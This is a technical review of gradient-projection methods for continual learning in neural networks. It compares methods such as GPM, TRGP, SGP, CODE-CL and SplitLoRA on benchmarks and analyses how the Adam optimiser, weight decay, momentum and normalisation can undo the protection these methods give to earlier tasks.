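| Benchmark | GPM: ACC (BWT) | TRGP: ACC (BWT) | GPM: just-learned | TRGP: just-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits | 93.91 (−3) | 96.34 (−0.8) | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.48 (−0.9) | 74.46 (−0.9) | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| miniImageNet | 60.41 (−0.7) | 61.78 (−0.5) | 61.1 | 62.3 |
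| 5-Datasets | 91.22 (−1) | 93.56 (−0.04) | 92.0 | 93.6 |

TRGP learned more than GPM on all four benchmarks and forgot no more on any of them. On permuted digits, however, the comparison is uneven because TRGP needs the task's identity to select its scaling matrices, while GPM uses one shared head and doesn't need it.

The choice of related tasks seems to matter. When TRGP had to select the same old tasks for every layer, its CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.3%. When it learned the pictures of clothing in 5-Datasets, it selected the handwritten digits or printed letters over the colour photographs and house numbers for nearly every layer. Like the clothing, the digits and letters are simple greyscale shapes.

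### Weighting directions by importance

A second approach lets new tasks change the shared weights along old directions, but by different amounts. Saha and Roy, in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, replace GPM's projected gradient G − GMMᵀ with

G − GMΛMᵀ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of importance values between 0 and 1. Their method, SGP, therefore keeps a share 1 − λᵢ of the gradient along stored direction i. For the first task, the importance of a direction with singular value σᵢ is

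λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σ_max)

The strongest direction always has an importance of 1. Increasing α moves the others towards 1, which brings SGP closer to GPM. The inputs (3.4, 3.8) and (4.6, 2.2) have singular values of about 7.1 and 1.4. If GPM stored both directions, it would block both completely. SGP blocks the stronger direction but keeps 67% of the gradient along the weaker one for α = 1, and 27% for α = 10.

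After each later task, SGP calculates how strongly the new inputs use each stored direction and adds the result to that direction's importance, up to a maximum of 1. Directions that many tasks use therefore become fully blocked. After 20 miniImageNet tasks, only about 18% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier were fully blocked.

On CIFAR-100, SGP reached a final accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 72.5% for GPM. New tasks started about five points higher, and forgetting rose by about one point. On miniImageNet, new tasks started about four points higher, and BWT was −1.5. Saha and Roy also trained agents on six Atari games in sequence. SGP accumulated 12% more reward than GPM overall, and GPM fell well behind on the fifth game. This fits the idea that strict projection hurts performance more as protected directions build up, although the experiment used only three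 random seeds.

Partial protection slows movement along an old direction but doesn't limit how far the weights can eventually move. In the running example, suppose the old direction (1, 0) has an importance of 0.5, and the new input is (0.6, 0.8) with target 0. Training ends near the weights (0.78, −0.59), so the old output falls to 0.78, compared with 0.64 under plain training and 1 under strict projection. The drop is limited because most of the correction comes from movement along the free direction. Partial protection is weakest when the new input is (1, 0) itself, where strict projection would block learning completely. There is then no free direction to move along, and enough training takes the old output all the way to 0.

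Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy (2024), in *CODE-CL*, use a soft projector called a conceptor. If S is the average of xxᵀ over a sample of old layer inputs, the conceptor is

C = S(S + a⁻²I)⁻¹

and the gradient becomes G − GC. The constant a, the aperture, controls how strongly the method protects old inputs. Along a direction with average energy e, the method keeps a share 1/(1 + a²e) of the gradient. For the two vectors above, whose average energies are 25 and 1, an aperture of 1 keeps 4% along the strong direction and 50% along the weak one. An aperture of 6 keeps 0.1% and 3%.

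OWM reduces the gradient in the same way as CODE-CL, but uses batch averages instead of individual layer inputs. It also combines tasks as CODE-CL does. If two tasks each half-protect a direction, CODE-CL's rule for merging conceptors gives a protection of two thirds, whereas SGP would add the halves and block the direction completely.

CODE-CL then adds a form of reuse similar to TRGP's. Where a layer's old and new inputs overlap enough, it finds the 80 most important directions they share and learns an 80 × 80 matrix that recombines the existing weights along them. CODE-CL can pick individual directions from all earlier tasks, whereas TRGP reuses an old task's whole subspace. Using more or fewer than 80 directions changed accuracy but had little effect on forgetting, as expected, because each matrix belongs to only one task.

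### Choosing which directions to protect

Zhao and colleagues build on their finding that updates interfere more in directions that several old tasks share. Their method, Space Decoupling, divides the stored subspace in two. The shared part collects the overlaps between each task's subspace and those of the tasks before it, and the specific part contains the rest. If M_S and M_R hold their directions, the gradient becomes

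G − (1 − ζ_S)GM_SM_Sᵀ − (1 − ζ_R)GM_RM_Rᵀ

The method treats the shared part more strictly in two ways. It stores enough directions to capture 99% of that part but only 94% of the specific part, and it sets ζ_S to 0.000001 and ζ_R to 0.00005.

Those last two values are probably too small to contribute much. Even if training on a ten-class task took 15,000 steps, about 200 passes over the data, the gradient let through along the specific directions would add up to less than one ordinary step. The ablation on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks supports this. Storing fewer directions raised GPM's final accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0%, while letting some gradient through raised it only to 78.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from strict projection against a smaller subspace.

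With both changes, just-learned accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.3% on 10 CIFAR-100 tasks, from 78.5% to 81.4% on 20, and from 61.1% to 63.0% on miniImageNet. BWT also improved slightly each time. Space Decoupling achieves these small gains without task-specific parameters.

To test whether a lower energy threshold alone would have achieved the same, Zhao and colleagues tried a version that chose the strictly protected directions by singular value instead of by overlap. On the 20 tasks, it reached a final accuracy of 78.3% and a BWT of −1.9, compared with 80.4% and −0.8 for Space Decoupling and 77.1% and −0.9 for plain GPM. Relative to plain GPM, protecting strong directions improved new learning but increased forgetting, while protecting shared directions improved new learning with slightly less forgetting. The choice of which directions to give up can therefore matter as much as the number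 given up.

Chen and Song's Class Gradient Projection applies the energy threshold to each class separately, to protect unusual classes better than GPM does. This tightens the constraint. On CIFAR-100, it nearly eliminated forgetting (a BWT of −0.1) but lowered final accuracy to 69.2%, three points below GPM.

They then loosened the constraint in two ways. They built one joint subspace for classes whose average layer inputs point in similar directions, and they added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of two altered versions of the same image and pushes other images' features away.

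| Method | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | Just-learned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 58.32 | −22.96 | 79.0 |
| GPM | 72.25 | 0.17 | 72.1 |
| Separate subspace for each class | 69.19 | −0.08 | 69.3 |
| Similar classes merged | 72.61 | −1.64 | 74.1 |
| Merged, with contrastive loss | 74.26 | −0.37 | 74.6 |

Merging similar classes improved new learning by nearly five points but increased forgetting by about 1.6 points, which left final accuracy close to GPM's. Adding the contrastive loss then reduced the forgetting, and the full method finished two points ahead of GPM. That lead doesn't show that subspaces for each class are better than subspaces for each task, because the contrastive loss uses altered images and GPM's training did not.

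### How large should the free subspace be?

All these methods require someone to choose thresholds or scaling constants. In *SplitLoRA*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to derive the number of free directions from an explicit sum of old and new losses. Their method works on pretrained models with LoRA and finds the free directions from the average gradient of the old tasks, G_old, instead of from layer inputs.

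Suppose training on task t subtracts a step D from a layer's weights, and G_t is the new task's gradient. If no loss curves more sharply than a constant L, the total change in loss over all t tasks is at most

−(t − 1)⟨D, G_old⟩ − ⟨D, G_t⟩ + (tL/2)‖D‖²

where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the dot product, taken over all the entries of two matrices. The first term is the stability loss, which is positive when the step opposes the old gradients. The second is the plasticity loss, which becomes more negative as the new task improves. (Qiu and colleagues write D as a change added to the weights, but their signs are correct only if training subtracts it.)

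Now restrict D to the k directions, out of d, in which G_old is weakest. To calculate the effect, Qiu and colleagues assume that the new task's update is spread evenly over all directions. On average, the restriction then keeps a share k/d of the improvement on the new task and a share ε(k) of the damage to old ones, where ε(k) is the sum of the k smallest singular values of G_old divided by the sum of all of them. They leave out the squared term. If ρ is the ratio of the new task's improvement to the average damage per old task, the best k minimises

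(t − 1)ε(k) − ρk/d

Freeing one more direction lowers the total as long as its singular value is less than ρ/(t − 1) times the average singular value. Qiu and colleagues set ρ to 20, so for the second task the method frees every direction whose singular value is below 20 times the average. By the 20th task, it frees only those with singular values below about 1.05 times the average. SplitLoRA then fixes one of LoRA's two small matrices to random combinations of the free directions and trains only the other, which keeps every update inside the free subspace.

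The derivation makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't settle it, because the true ρ changes during training and fixing it at 20 is another way of choosing how much forgetting to accept. The derivation also assumes that updates are spread evenly, whereas Peng and colleagues found that new updates fall disproportionately on the directions to which old tasks are most sensitive. Finally, the rule leaves out the squared term, which accounts for most of the damage once a network has learned its old tasks well.

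On ten tasks from ImageNet-R, SplitLoRA reached 81.0% accuracy. InfLoRA, a related method that sets the size of the free subspace with a fixed threshold, reached 78.1%, and joint training reached 84.1%. When Qiu and colleagues varied ρ from 1 to 30, both new learning and forgetting increased, but final accuracy stayed between 80.9% and 81.4%. The exact size of the free subspace therefore can't explain much of SplitLoRA's lead over InfLoRA.

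Later tasks may need few changes to a pretrained network. In a 20-task experiment, Qiu and colleagues adapted the network to the first task, then trained only the classifier. Accuracy on the other 19 tasks still averaged 74.8%, compared with 81.5% for SplitLoRA.

### Combining projection with replay

The methods so far use old inputs or gradients to estimate which directions are safe to release. Stored examples allow a more direct test of whether a change would harm an old task. *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses them to adjust the importance of each direction during training. Its method, FS-DGPM, has the same update rule as SGP, but G comes from a mixture of new and stored examples. Each importance value starts at 1, falls when the new task's gradient and the mixture's gradient agree along that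 direction, and rises when they conflict.

FS-DGPM also looks for flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes raise the loss only slightly. Before each update, it finds a small weight change within the old-input subspace that raises the new task's loss as much as possible, then calculates G at the changed weights.

| Benchmark | Method | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | Just-learned accuracy (%) |
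|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | GPM | 73.18 | −1.17 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Replay | 70.07 | −7.70 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | FS-DGPM | 74.33 | −2.71 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of related classes | GPM | 57.33 | −0.37 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of related classes | Replay | 51.64 | −7.86 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of related classes | FS-DGPM | 58.81 | −2.97 | 61.6 |
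| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | GPM | 67.39 | 1.45 | 66.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | FS-DGPM | 70.41 | −2.11 | 72.5 |

FS-DGPM learned new CIFAR-100 tasks about as well as replay or better, and forgot much less. Compared with GPM, it scored 2.6 to 6.5 points higher on learning new tasks but forgot 1.5 to 3.6 points more.

The adjustable importance values seem to contribute little of this. With the search for flat regions but without these values, final accuracy was 74.0% on the ten tasks and 58.6% on the 20, within half a point of the full method. With the values but without the search, accuracy on the 20 tasks was 56.8%, slightly below GPM.

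In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess and colleagues give a more general reason to combine replay and projection. Replay changes the training objective by adding an estimate of the old tasks' loss to the new task's loss, while projection changes the path the weights take during optimisation. A method can therefore do both. In a network with many good solutions, the path also affects where training ends, as in the running example.

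Their main evidence is the stability gap, a sharp but often temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks when training on a new one begins. They found it even when the network trained on all the old data along with the new. A better estimate of the old loss therefore can't remove the gap, but improving the path the optimizer takes through weight space might.

Hess and colleagues preregistered their experiments and combined replay with the projection rules of GEM and A-GEM, which use the gradients of stored examples. The table shows final accuracy in per cent after several passes over each task's data.

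| Benchmark | Replay | Replay with GEM's projection | All old data | All old data with GEM's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 91.9 | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100, same answers but new kinds of image | 48.6 | 23.9 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes | 22.8 | 7.1 | 32.2 | 16.5 |
| miniImageNet, new classes | 16.9 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 3.3 |

On rotated digits, GEM's projection improved final accuracy and modestly reduced the stability gap when added to replay. On the other benchmarks it often made training collapse. A-GEM's version made no clear difference anywhere, and the algebra suggests why. On task t, replay already follows the gradient g/t + (1 − 1/t)g_old, where g comes from the new examples and g_old from the stored ones. A-GEM steps in only if this combination opposes g_old, which requires

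g · g_old < −(t − 1)‖g_old‖²

The conflict needed grows with every task, so A-GEM rarely has anything to correct.

These results count against adding GEM's rule to replay, but they don't test projection against old inputs. FS-DGPM, which combines projection with replay, is closer to such a test. It reached a higher final accuracy than either GPM or replay alone, but it also searches for flat regions of the loss, so the gain may not come from the combination.

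### What pays for the gain

Comparing methods across papers is risky because GPM's score varies so much from one paper to another. Apolinario and colleagues reran several methods with the original code, which gives a more even comparison. All the networks had a separate head for each task. Just-learned accuracy is again calculated from the other two columns.

| Benchmark | Method | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | Just-learned accuracy (%) |
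|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | GPM | 72.06 | −0.2 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRGP | 75.24 | −0.1 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SGP | 75.69 | −1.4 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CODE-CL | 77.21 | −1.1 | 78.2 |
| miniImageNet | GPM | 66.26 | −0.9 | 67.1 |
| miniImageNet | TRGP | 65.08 | −0.5 | 65.6 |
| miniImageNet | SGP | 68.50 | −2.0 | 70.4 |
| miniImageNet | CODE-CL | 71.16 | −1.1 | 72.2 |
| 5-Datasets | GPM | 90.70 | −1.0 | 91.5 |
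| 5-Datasets | TRGP | 92.81 | −0.1 | 92.9 |
| 5-Datasets | SGP | 90.42 | −1.6 | 91.7 |
| 5-Datasets | CODE-CL | 93.51 | −0.1 | 93.6 |

On CIFAR-100, SGP improves new learning by almost five points in exchange for about one point of forgetting, which most users would accept. On 5-Datasets, it barely improves new learning and forgets slightly more.

TRGP learns new tasks better than GPM on CIFAR-100 without forgetting more, and on 5-Datasets it both learns better and forgets less. On miniImageNet it learns less than GPM, although Lin and colleagues found a small gain there. Their GPM baseline was trained for ten passes, whereas these runs allowed up to 100, so some of TRGP's original advantage may have been faster learning. CUBER, an extension of TRGP that also permits updates along old directions when old and new gradients agree, scored within a point of TRGP on all three benchmarks. It is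 designed to improve performance on old tasks, but its BWT on CIFAR-100 was only 0.1.

CODE-CL learns the most on every benchmark and forgets at most about one point more than GPM, but its CIFAR-100 result is uncertain. The table implies that its just-learned accuracy is 6.0 points higher than GPM's, while Apolinario and colleagues report a lead of 3.9 points elsewhere in the paper, which would be less than SGP's 4.7. Even a 3.9-point gain would recover more than half of the seven points lost to strict projection.

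The methods that achieve these gains have different drawbacks. Saha and Roy found that SGP needs up to 17% more training time than GPM and almost no extra memory, so its main drawback is forgetting. TRGP takes up to 78% longer than GPM and can need about ten times the memory. FS-DGPM takes about ten times as long as GPM and has to store old examples. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, CODE-CL adds about 170,000 numbers for every task that uses its reuse step, and like TRGP it needs the task's identity to choose which ones to use.

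Loosening the constraint also requires tuning, because the best degree of protection differs between benchmarks. Saha and Roy set SGP's α to 1 for miniImageNet, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 25 for the Atari games. CODE-CL's accuracy peaked at an aperture of 6 on CIFAR-100 and 16 on miniImageNet, and raising the aperture reduced forgetting on both. Someone training a network on tasks as they arrive can't run the whole sequence several times to find the best value.

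## What breaks the protection in ordinary training?

Gradient projection protects an old task only if the weight change that training applies is orthogonal to the old inputs. But most training recipes do more than subtract the gradient from the weights. The Adam optimiser rescales the gradient, weight decay shrinks every weight, and momentum carries over gradients from the previous task. Batch normalisation can change old outputs while the weights stay the same. Any of these can violate the conditions of the exact no-forgetting guarantee, even if the projected gradient is orthogonal to the old inputs.

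### How Adam undoes the projection

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One (m) averages the gradient g, and the other (v) averages its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight by −ηm / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂. Because of the division by √v, weights with small gradients change about as much per step as weights with large gradients.

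Adam divides each weight's gradient by its own divisor, so it can turn an orthogonal gradient into a step that isn't orthogonal. In the earlier example, subtracting the projection of (1, 2) onto the line through (4, 3) left (−0.6, 0.8). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, which gives (−1, 1). The dot product of (−1, 1) with the old input (4, 3) is −1 instead of 0. Adam subtracts this step from the weights, so with a step size of 0.001 the old output rises by 0.001, and 1,000 similar steps would raise it by 1.

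The problem disappears when the old input lies along a single axis, which is rare for real layer inputs. For the old input (1, 0), the projected gradient (0, 0.48) becomes (0, 1), which is still orthogonal to it.

Saha and Roy saw the effect when they trained agents on three Atari games in sequence. When they passed projected gradients to Adam, agents using either GPM or SGP forgot old games about as badly as an unprotected agent. They fixed this by projecting Adam's output instead, as Adam-NSCL does. Earlier projection methods such as GPM, OWM and OGD had used plain gradient descent, where projecting the gradient is the same as projecting the step.

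In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) compared different places to apply the projection by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 60 Adam steps on eight examples. Their method protects the strongest 99% of the singular directions of the pretrained weights, instead of directions found from old inputs. Adam interferes with both kinds of projection in the same way. All four versions fitted the examples almost perfectly.

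| Where the projection acts | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient only | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient and final update | 0% | 3.28 |
| Final update only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting the final update alone worked best. Projecting the gradient as well kept the weight change out of the protected directions but raised the loss 25 times as much. This is probably because Adam then receives only the small remaining gradient, so √v is small too, and dividing by it scales the step back up to normal size. When Adam receives the full gradient, the projection removes most of a normal-sized step and leaves a small one.

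### When partial projection cancels itself

The same rescaling affects methods that remove only part of the gradient along old directions. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, analyse a method that removes a share α of it. If both of Adam's averages receive the reduced gradient, then m and √v both shrink by a factor of 1 − α along the protected direction. The effective step size there, η/√v, therefore grows by a factor of

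1 / (1 − α)

Suppose α = 0.5, the protected direction lies along a single weight, and that weight's gradient is steady at 0.4.

- Without protection, Adam's step is η × 0.4 / 0.4 = η.
- If both averages receive the halved gradient, the step is η × 0.2 / 0.2 = η, so the protection has no effect.
- If m receives the halved gradient and v the original one, the step is η × 0.2 / 0.4 = η/2, as intended.

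Hu and colleagues measured a 2.14-fold increase in the effective step size at α = 0.5, where the formula predicts a 2-fold increase. Across eight values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, the prediction was within 8% of the measurement. The formula goes to infinity at α = 1, but strict projection leaves no gradient along such a direction for Adam to amplify. The problem with strict projection under Adam is the loss of orthogonality described above.

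The repair gives v the original gradient and m the reduced one. It also weakens protection when the tasks overlap, by setting α = 0.5 × (1 − s). Here s is a running average of the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in protected directions.

They tested it on a language model with 256 million weights, trained in turn on eight kinds of text, including encyclopaedia articles, news, books and code comments. The comparison included Adam-NSCL and FOPNG, a method that Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. The table gives average forgetting, which is how far the score on each kind of text had worsened from its best value by the end of training, so lower is better.

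| Method | Ordinary stream | High-overlap stream |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| FOPNG | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Adam-NSCL | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.5% replay buffer | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Reduced gradient in both averages, fixed α | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Reduced gradient in both averages, adaptive α | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Original gradient in v, fixed α | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Original gradient in v, adaptive α (full repair) | 9.1 | 9.4 |

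On the ordinary stream, standard projection still helps, and the full repair beats the best standard method by only 1.2. There is good evidence that the inflated step size matters here. When Hu and colleagues rescaled v to cancel the inflation and changed nothing else, forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.4, most of the way to 9.1.

When overlap is high, standard projection barely helps, and Adam's averages explain only part of the failure. Feeding the original gradient to v, Adam's second-moment average, while keeping the protection at fixed strength made forgetting worse than no protection. Weakening the protection as overlap rose reduced forgetting from 12.6 to 10.8 with v unchanged, and changing v too reduced it to 9.4. In this setting, weakening the protection accounted for more of the improvement than changing v.

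The high-overlap stream is also unusual, with a median overlap of 0.52, while only 2.6% of the transitions in the natural streams exceeded 0.5. A natural stream of 16 kinds of text gave a similar ranking, with forgetting of 14.7 for FOPNG, 15.0 for Adam-NSCL, 12.8 for replay and 10.2 for the repair. Hu and colleagues give no unprotected result for that stream, so these figures don't show whether standard projection had stopped working there.

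Some of the other results don't fit the explanation well. Hu and colleagues classify Adam-NSCL as a method that feeds a reduced gradient into both averages, but the original version projects Adam's finished update, so v should receive the full gradient. Their repair also reduced forgetting by 0.9 under gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't use v. One control, which puts the original gradient in m and the reduced one in v, scores 12.1 for forgetting in one comparison and 13.4 in another, apparently under the same conditions.

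Hu and colleagues note that their formula is exact only when the protected direction lies along a single weight, and they treat the inflated step size as one contributing cause of forgetting. They found the same pattern in a 7-billion-weight language model fine-tuned with LoRA, but did not test larger models or optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient. They also warn that protecting old behaviour preserves any unsafe or biased behaviour too.

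*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps weight matrices well conditioned. The paper warns that mixing the penalty's gradient into Adam's averages, m and v, can rescale the updates for the task. Its optimiser therefore applies the penalty as a separate step, as many training recipes already do with weight decay. In a projection method, however, a separate step can bypass the projection.

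### Weight decay

In AdamW, a common variant of Adam, weight decay acts separately from the gradient. If U is the projected update and λ is the strength of the decay, one step is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU

For an old input x in the stored subspace, Ux = 0, so each step multiplies the layer's output Wx by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, this factor is 0.9999. After 10,000 steps, the output is

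0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ × Wx ≈ 0.37 × Wx

The weights' components along protected directions shrink to the same 37%. The new task's gradient can counteract the decay in the free directions, but projection removes any gradient that would restore the weights along the protected ones.

In the running example, the old output falls from 1 to 0.37, which puts it on the wrong side of a cut-off at 0.5. A classifier may be less affected. If the network has no biases and its units only replace negative values with zero, the decay multiplies all the class scores for a protected input by the same positive number, so the highest score stays highest. But with three layers, the gaps between scores shrink to about 5% of their original size (0.37³), so a small error from imperfect projection can change the answer.

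One remedy is to project the weight decay along with the update, so that it acts only in the free directions. Another is to decay only the change in the weights since the last task, which already lies in the free subspace if projection has worked.

*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) builds the protected directions from past updates and projects the final update a second time to make it exactly orthogonal to them. It then applies weight decay outside the projection, so the protected weights still shrink unless the decay is set to zero. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, FOGO reached 72.1% accuracy and GPM reached 70.7% with similar memory, although FOGO's result varied by 1.3 points between runs.

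### Momentum, normalisation and task boundaries

When a task ends, Adam's running average m still contains that task's recent gradients. GPM has just added the task's inputs to its protected directions, so this leftover momentum can push the weights along them even if every new gradient is projected. With β₁ = 0.9, the leftover part shrinks by a tenth at each step. If we ignore Adam's rescaling, it moves the weights as far in total as nine steps at its initial size (0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9).

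Resetting m at the start of each task or projecting the final update prevents this. The damage may be small anyway, since it happens only once per task. When Hu and colleagues projected the whole of m instead of only the new gradients, forgetting fell from 9.1 to 8.9, a difference within the variation between runs. Projecting v as well reduced forgetting to 8.4, but the model then adapted to new text more slowly.

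Batch normalisation can do more damage through its running averages. At test time, it subtracts a unit's running mean from its activation and divides by the running standard deviation. Suppose a unit's activation on an old example is 3, its running mean is 2 and its running standard deviation is 1. The normalised value is then 1. If the unit has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on a new task, training on that task moves the old example's normalised value towards (3 − 4) / 2 = −0.5, which the next activation function may replace with zero. With a common setting, each batch moves the running values a tenth of the way to its own, so 20 batches move them 88% of the way to the new task's values.

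Saha and Roy avoid the problem as GPM does, by reusing the first task's batch normalisation parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also kept the running statistics fixed in an experiment with a pretrained network. Fixing these values protects old outputs, but statistics from earlier data may fit a new task poorly. Layer normalisation, which most language models use, calculates its statistics separately for each example, so it has no running averages to drift, though its learned scales and shifts still need protection.

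All these remedies require a signal that one task has ended and the next has begun. If the signal comes too late, GPM trains on new data before it has protected the task that just ended, and some of the layer inputs it then collects to protect that task come from the new one.

Hu and colleagues tested this by making the boundaries in their eight-part stream increasingly noisy. As the noise rose from 0% to 30%, forgetting rose from 11.0 to 12.9 under standard partial projection, but fell from 12.6 to 10.8 without protection and from 9.2 to 8.1 with their adaptive repair. By 20% noise, the model with standard projection was forgetting more than the unprotected one. Blurred boundaries probably let some old data into later training, where it acts as replay, and fixed projection may block the gradients that would learn from it.

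Nguyen and colleagues also tried detecting boundaries from drift in the data, which kept 93 to 97% of the performance achieved with known boundaries. They left streams that change continuously, without boundaries, to future work.

### Measuring orthogonality by the effect on predictions

Adam's rescaling causes trouble partly because whether two weight changes are orthogonal depends on the scale of each weight. Some methods therefore measure weight changes by how much they alter the network's predictions. They use the Fisher information matrix F, the same matrix whose diagonal gives the importance of each weight in EWC. A small weight change d shifts the predicted probabilities by about ½dᵀFd in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Two changes d and u are orthogonal in this sense if dᵀFu = 0.

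For example, suppose F is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so predictions are more sensitive to the first weight. The changes d = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1) have a dot product of zero, but they are not orthogonal under F, since dᵀFu = 4 − 1 = 3. The change (1, −4) is orthogonal to (1, 1) under F, since 4 − 4 = 0.

*ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) combines this idea with ordinary projection. It multiplies each new gradient by F⁻¹, which gives the natural gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest for a given small change in predictions. It stores old output gradients in the same rescaled form, then subtracts projections onto them, as OGD does. The table shows the results after 15 tasks.

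| Benchmark | Method | Forgetting (points) | Final accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the last task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits | OGD | 4.2 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
| Permuted digits | ONG | 58.7 | 32.5 | 96.4 |
| Rotated digits | OGD | 16.1 | 77.7 | 94.8 |
| Rotated digits | ONG | 28.7 | 69.1 | 97.7 |

ONG learned the last task about three points better but forgot far more. Yadav and colleagues suggest that natural gradients need a different kind of projection, and the algebra supports this. A small weight change d preserves an old output f if ∇f · d = 0, as in OGD, however we measure distance. ONG instead makes d orthogonal to F⁻¹∇f. If ∇f is (1, 1) and F is the matrix above, then F⁻¹∇f is (0.25, 1). The change (1, −0.25) is orthogonal to F⁻¹∇f but alters the old output by 0.75.

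FOPNG builds the Fisher matrix into the projection itself. Garg and colleagues store 80 output gradients per task as the columns of a matrix G, and estimate one Fisher matrix for the old tasks and another for the new one, keeping only the diagonals. With A = F_old G, the update direction is

d = F_new⁻¹Pg, where P = I − A(AᵀF_new⁻¹A)⁻¹Aᵀ

The method then scales d so that each step changes the new task's predictions by about the same amount.

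The stated aim is to make d orthogonal to the old gradients under F_old, so that Aᵀd = 0. The published formula gives Aᵀd = AᵀF_new⁻¹g − Aᵀg, which is usually not zero. Adding F_new⁻¹ after the final Aᵀ in P would correct the formula. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they tested only approximate orthogonality.

FOPNG nevertheless had higher final accuracy than OGD on four of five benchmarks, namely rotated digits, digits split into pairs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did poorly on permuted digits, possibly because the tasks in that benchmark have little in common. EWC performed about as well as FOPNG on rotated digits and was also strong on CIFAR-100. FOPNG took 40 to 80% longer to train than EWC or OGD, and its training time grows with the number of tasks.

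In Hu and colleagues' ordinary stream, forgetting was slightly lower with FOPNG (10.3) than with the other standard projection methods, OGD (10.9) and GPM (10.7). They ran FOPNG with Adam, though the original method has its own update rule.

### How to check that the protection works

Several useful checks need only the stored directions M, with no old data. Let ΔW be the total change in a layer's weights during a task. The share of it that lies in protected directions is

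‖ΔWM‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Under strict projection this should be zero apart from rounding error. The table lists this check with three others.

| Check | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the protected share of ΔW after each task | Zero | Projection before Adam, weight decay or leftover momentum |
| Compare the size of WM before and after a task | No change | Weight decay, if it has shrunk by about (1 − ηλ)ᴺ after N steps |
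| Run a few steps with every gradient set to zero | No weight changes | Weight decay or leftover momentum |
| Pass new data through the network in training mode with a learning rate of zero | No change in test outputs | Running averages in batch normalisation |

If storage and privacy rules allow, it also helps to keep a few old examples and record every layer's output on them at the end of their task. Comparing these records with the outputs after each later task shows where the protection failed. The failure is at the first layer whose output has changed, since every later layer then receives different inputs. An energy threshold below 1 allows some change, so the warning sign is a change much larger than the part of the inputs that M leaves uncovered would explain.

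The network's loss on old or general data should be measured separately, because it can rise even when the protected share is zero. This happened when Chavan and colleagues projected both the gradient and the update. They also track the KL divergence between the original and updated models' predictions on general text, which can reveal changes in behaviour that don't show up in accuracy.

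## Does projection work for large pretrained models?

Projection reduces forgetting in pretrained models with up to about 7 billion weights, the largest in the experiments below. Where the results allow a check, it also lowers starting scores on new tasks by one to six percentage points. Projection is much less reliable at protecting what a model learned in pretraining, because the pretraining data are usually unavailable and methods have to estimate the old-input subspace from something else.

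### What can stand in for the pretraining data

A method can still sample the layer inputs of each task learned after pretraining, as GPM does, and then discard the data. To cover pretraining too, it could pass some general text through the original model and protect the resulting layer inputs. Each layer receives one input vector per word or word fragment, so a few pages of text yield thousands of vectors. But those pages may cover only a few subjects, so the sample can miss directions that the model uses mainly for arithmetic or for another language.

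Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sculpting Subspaces* that the memory for layer inputs is impractical for models with billions of weights because it grows with every task. But it stops growing once every layer is full. In LLaMA-2 7B, the language model in several of these experiments, a full memory would hold about 5.5 billion numbers, slightly fewer than the model has weights.

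The weights are always available, and they contain whatever the model learned in pretraining. Nayak and colleagues therefore protect the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix. In the decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, the columns of V are directions in the layer's input space, and the singular values measure how strongly the layer amplifies each direction, not how much of the data lies along it. Suppose a layer multiplies the first entry of its input by 10 and the second by 0.5. The old input (0.1, 4) gives the output (1, 2), so most of the output comes from the weak direction. Protecting only the strong direction would cover less than 0.1% of this input's squared length.

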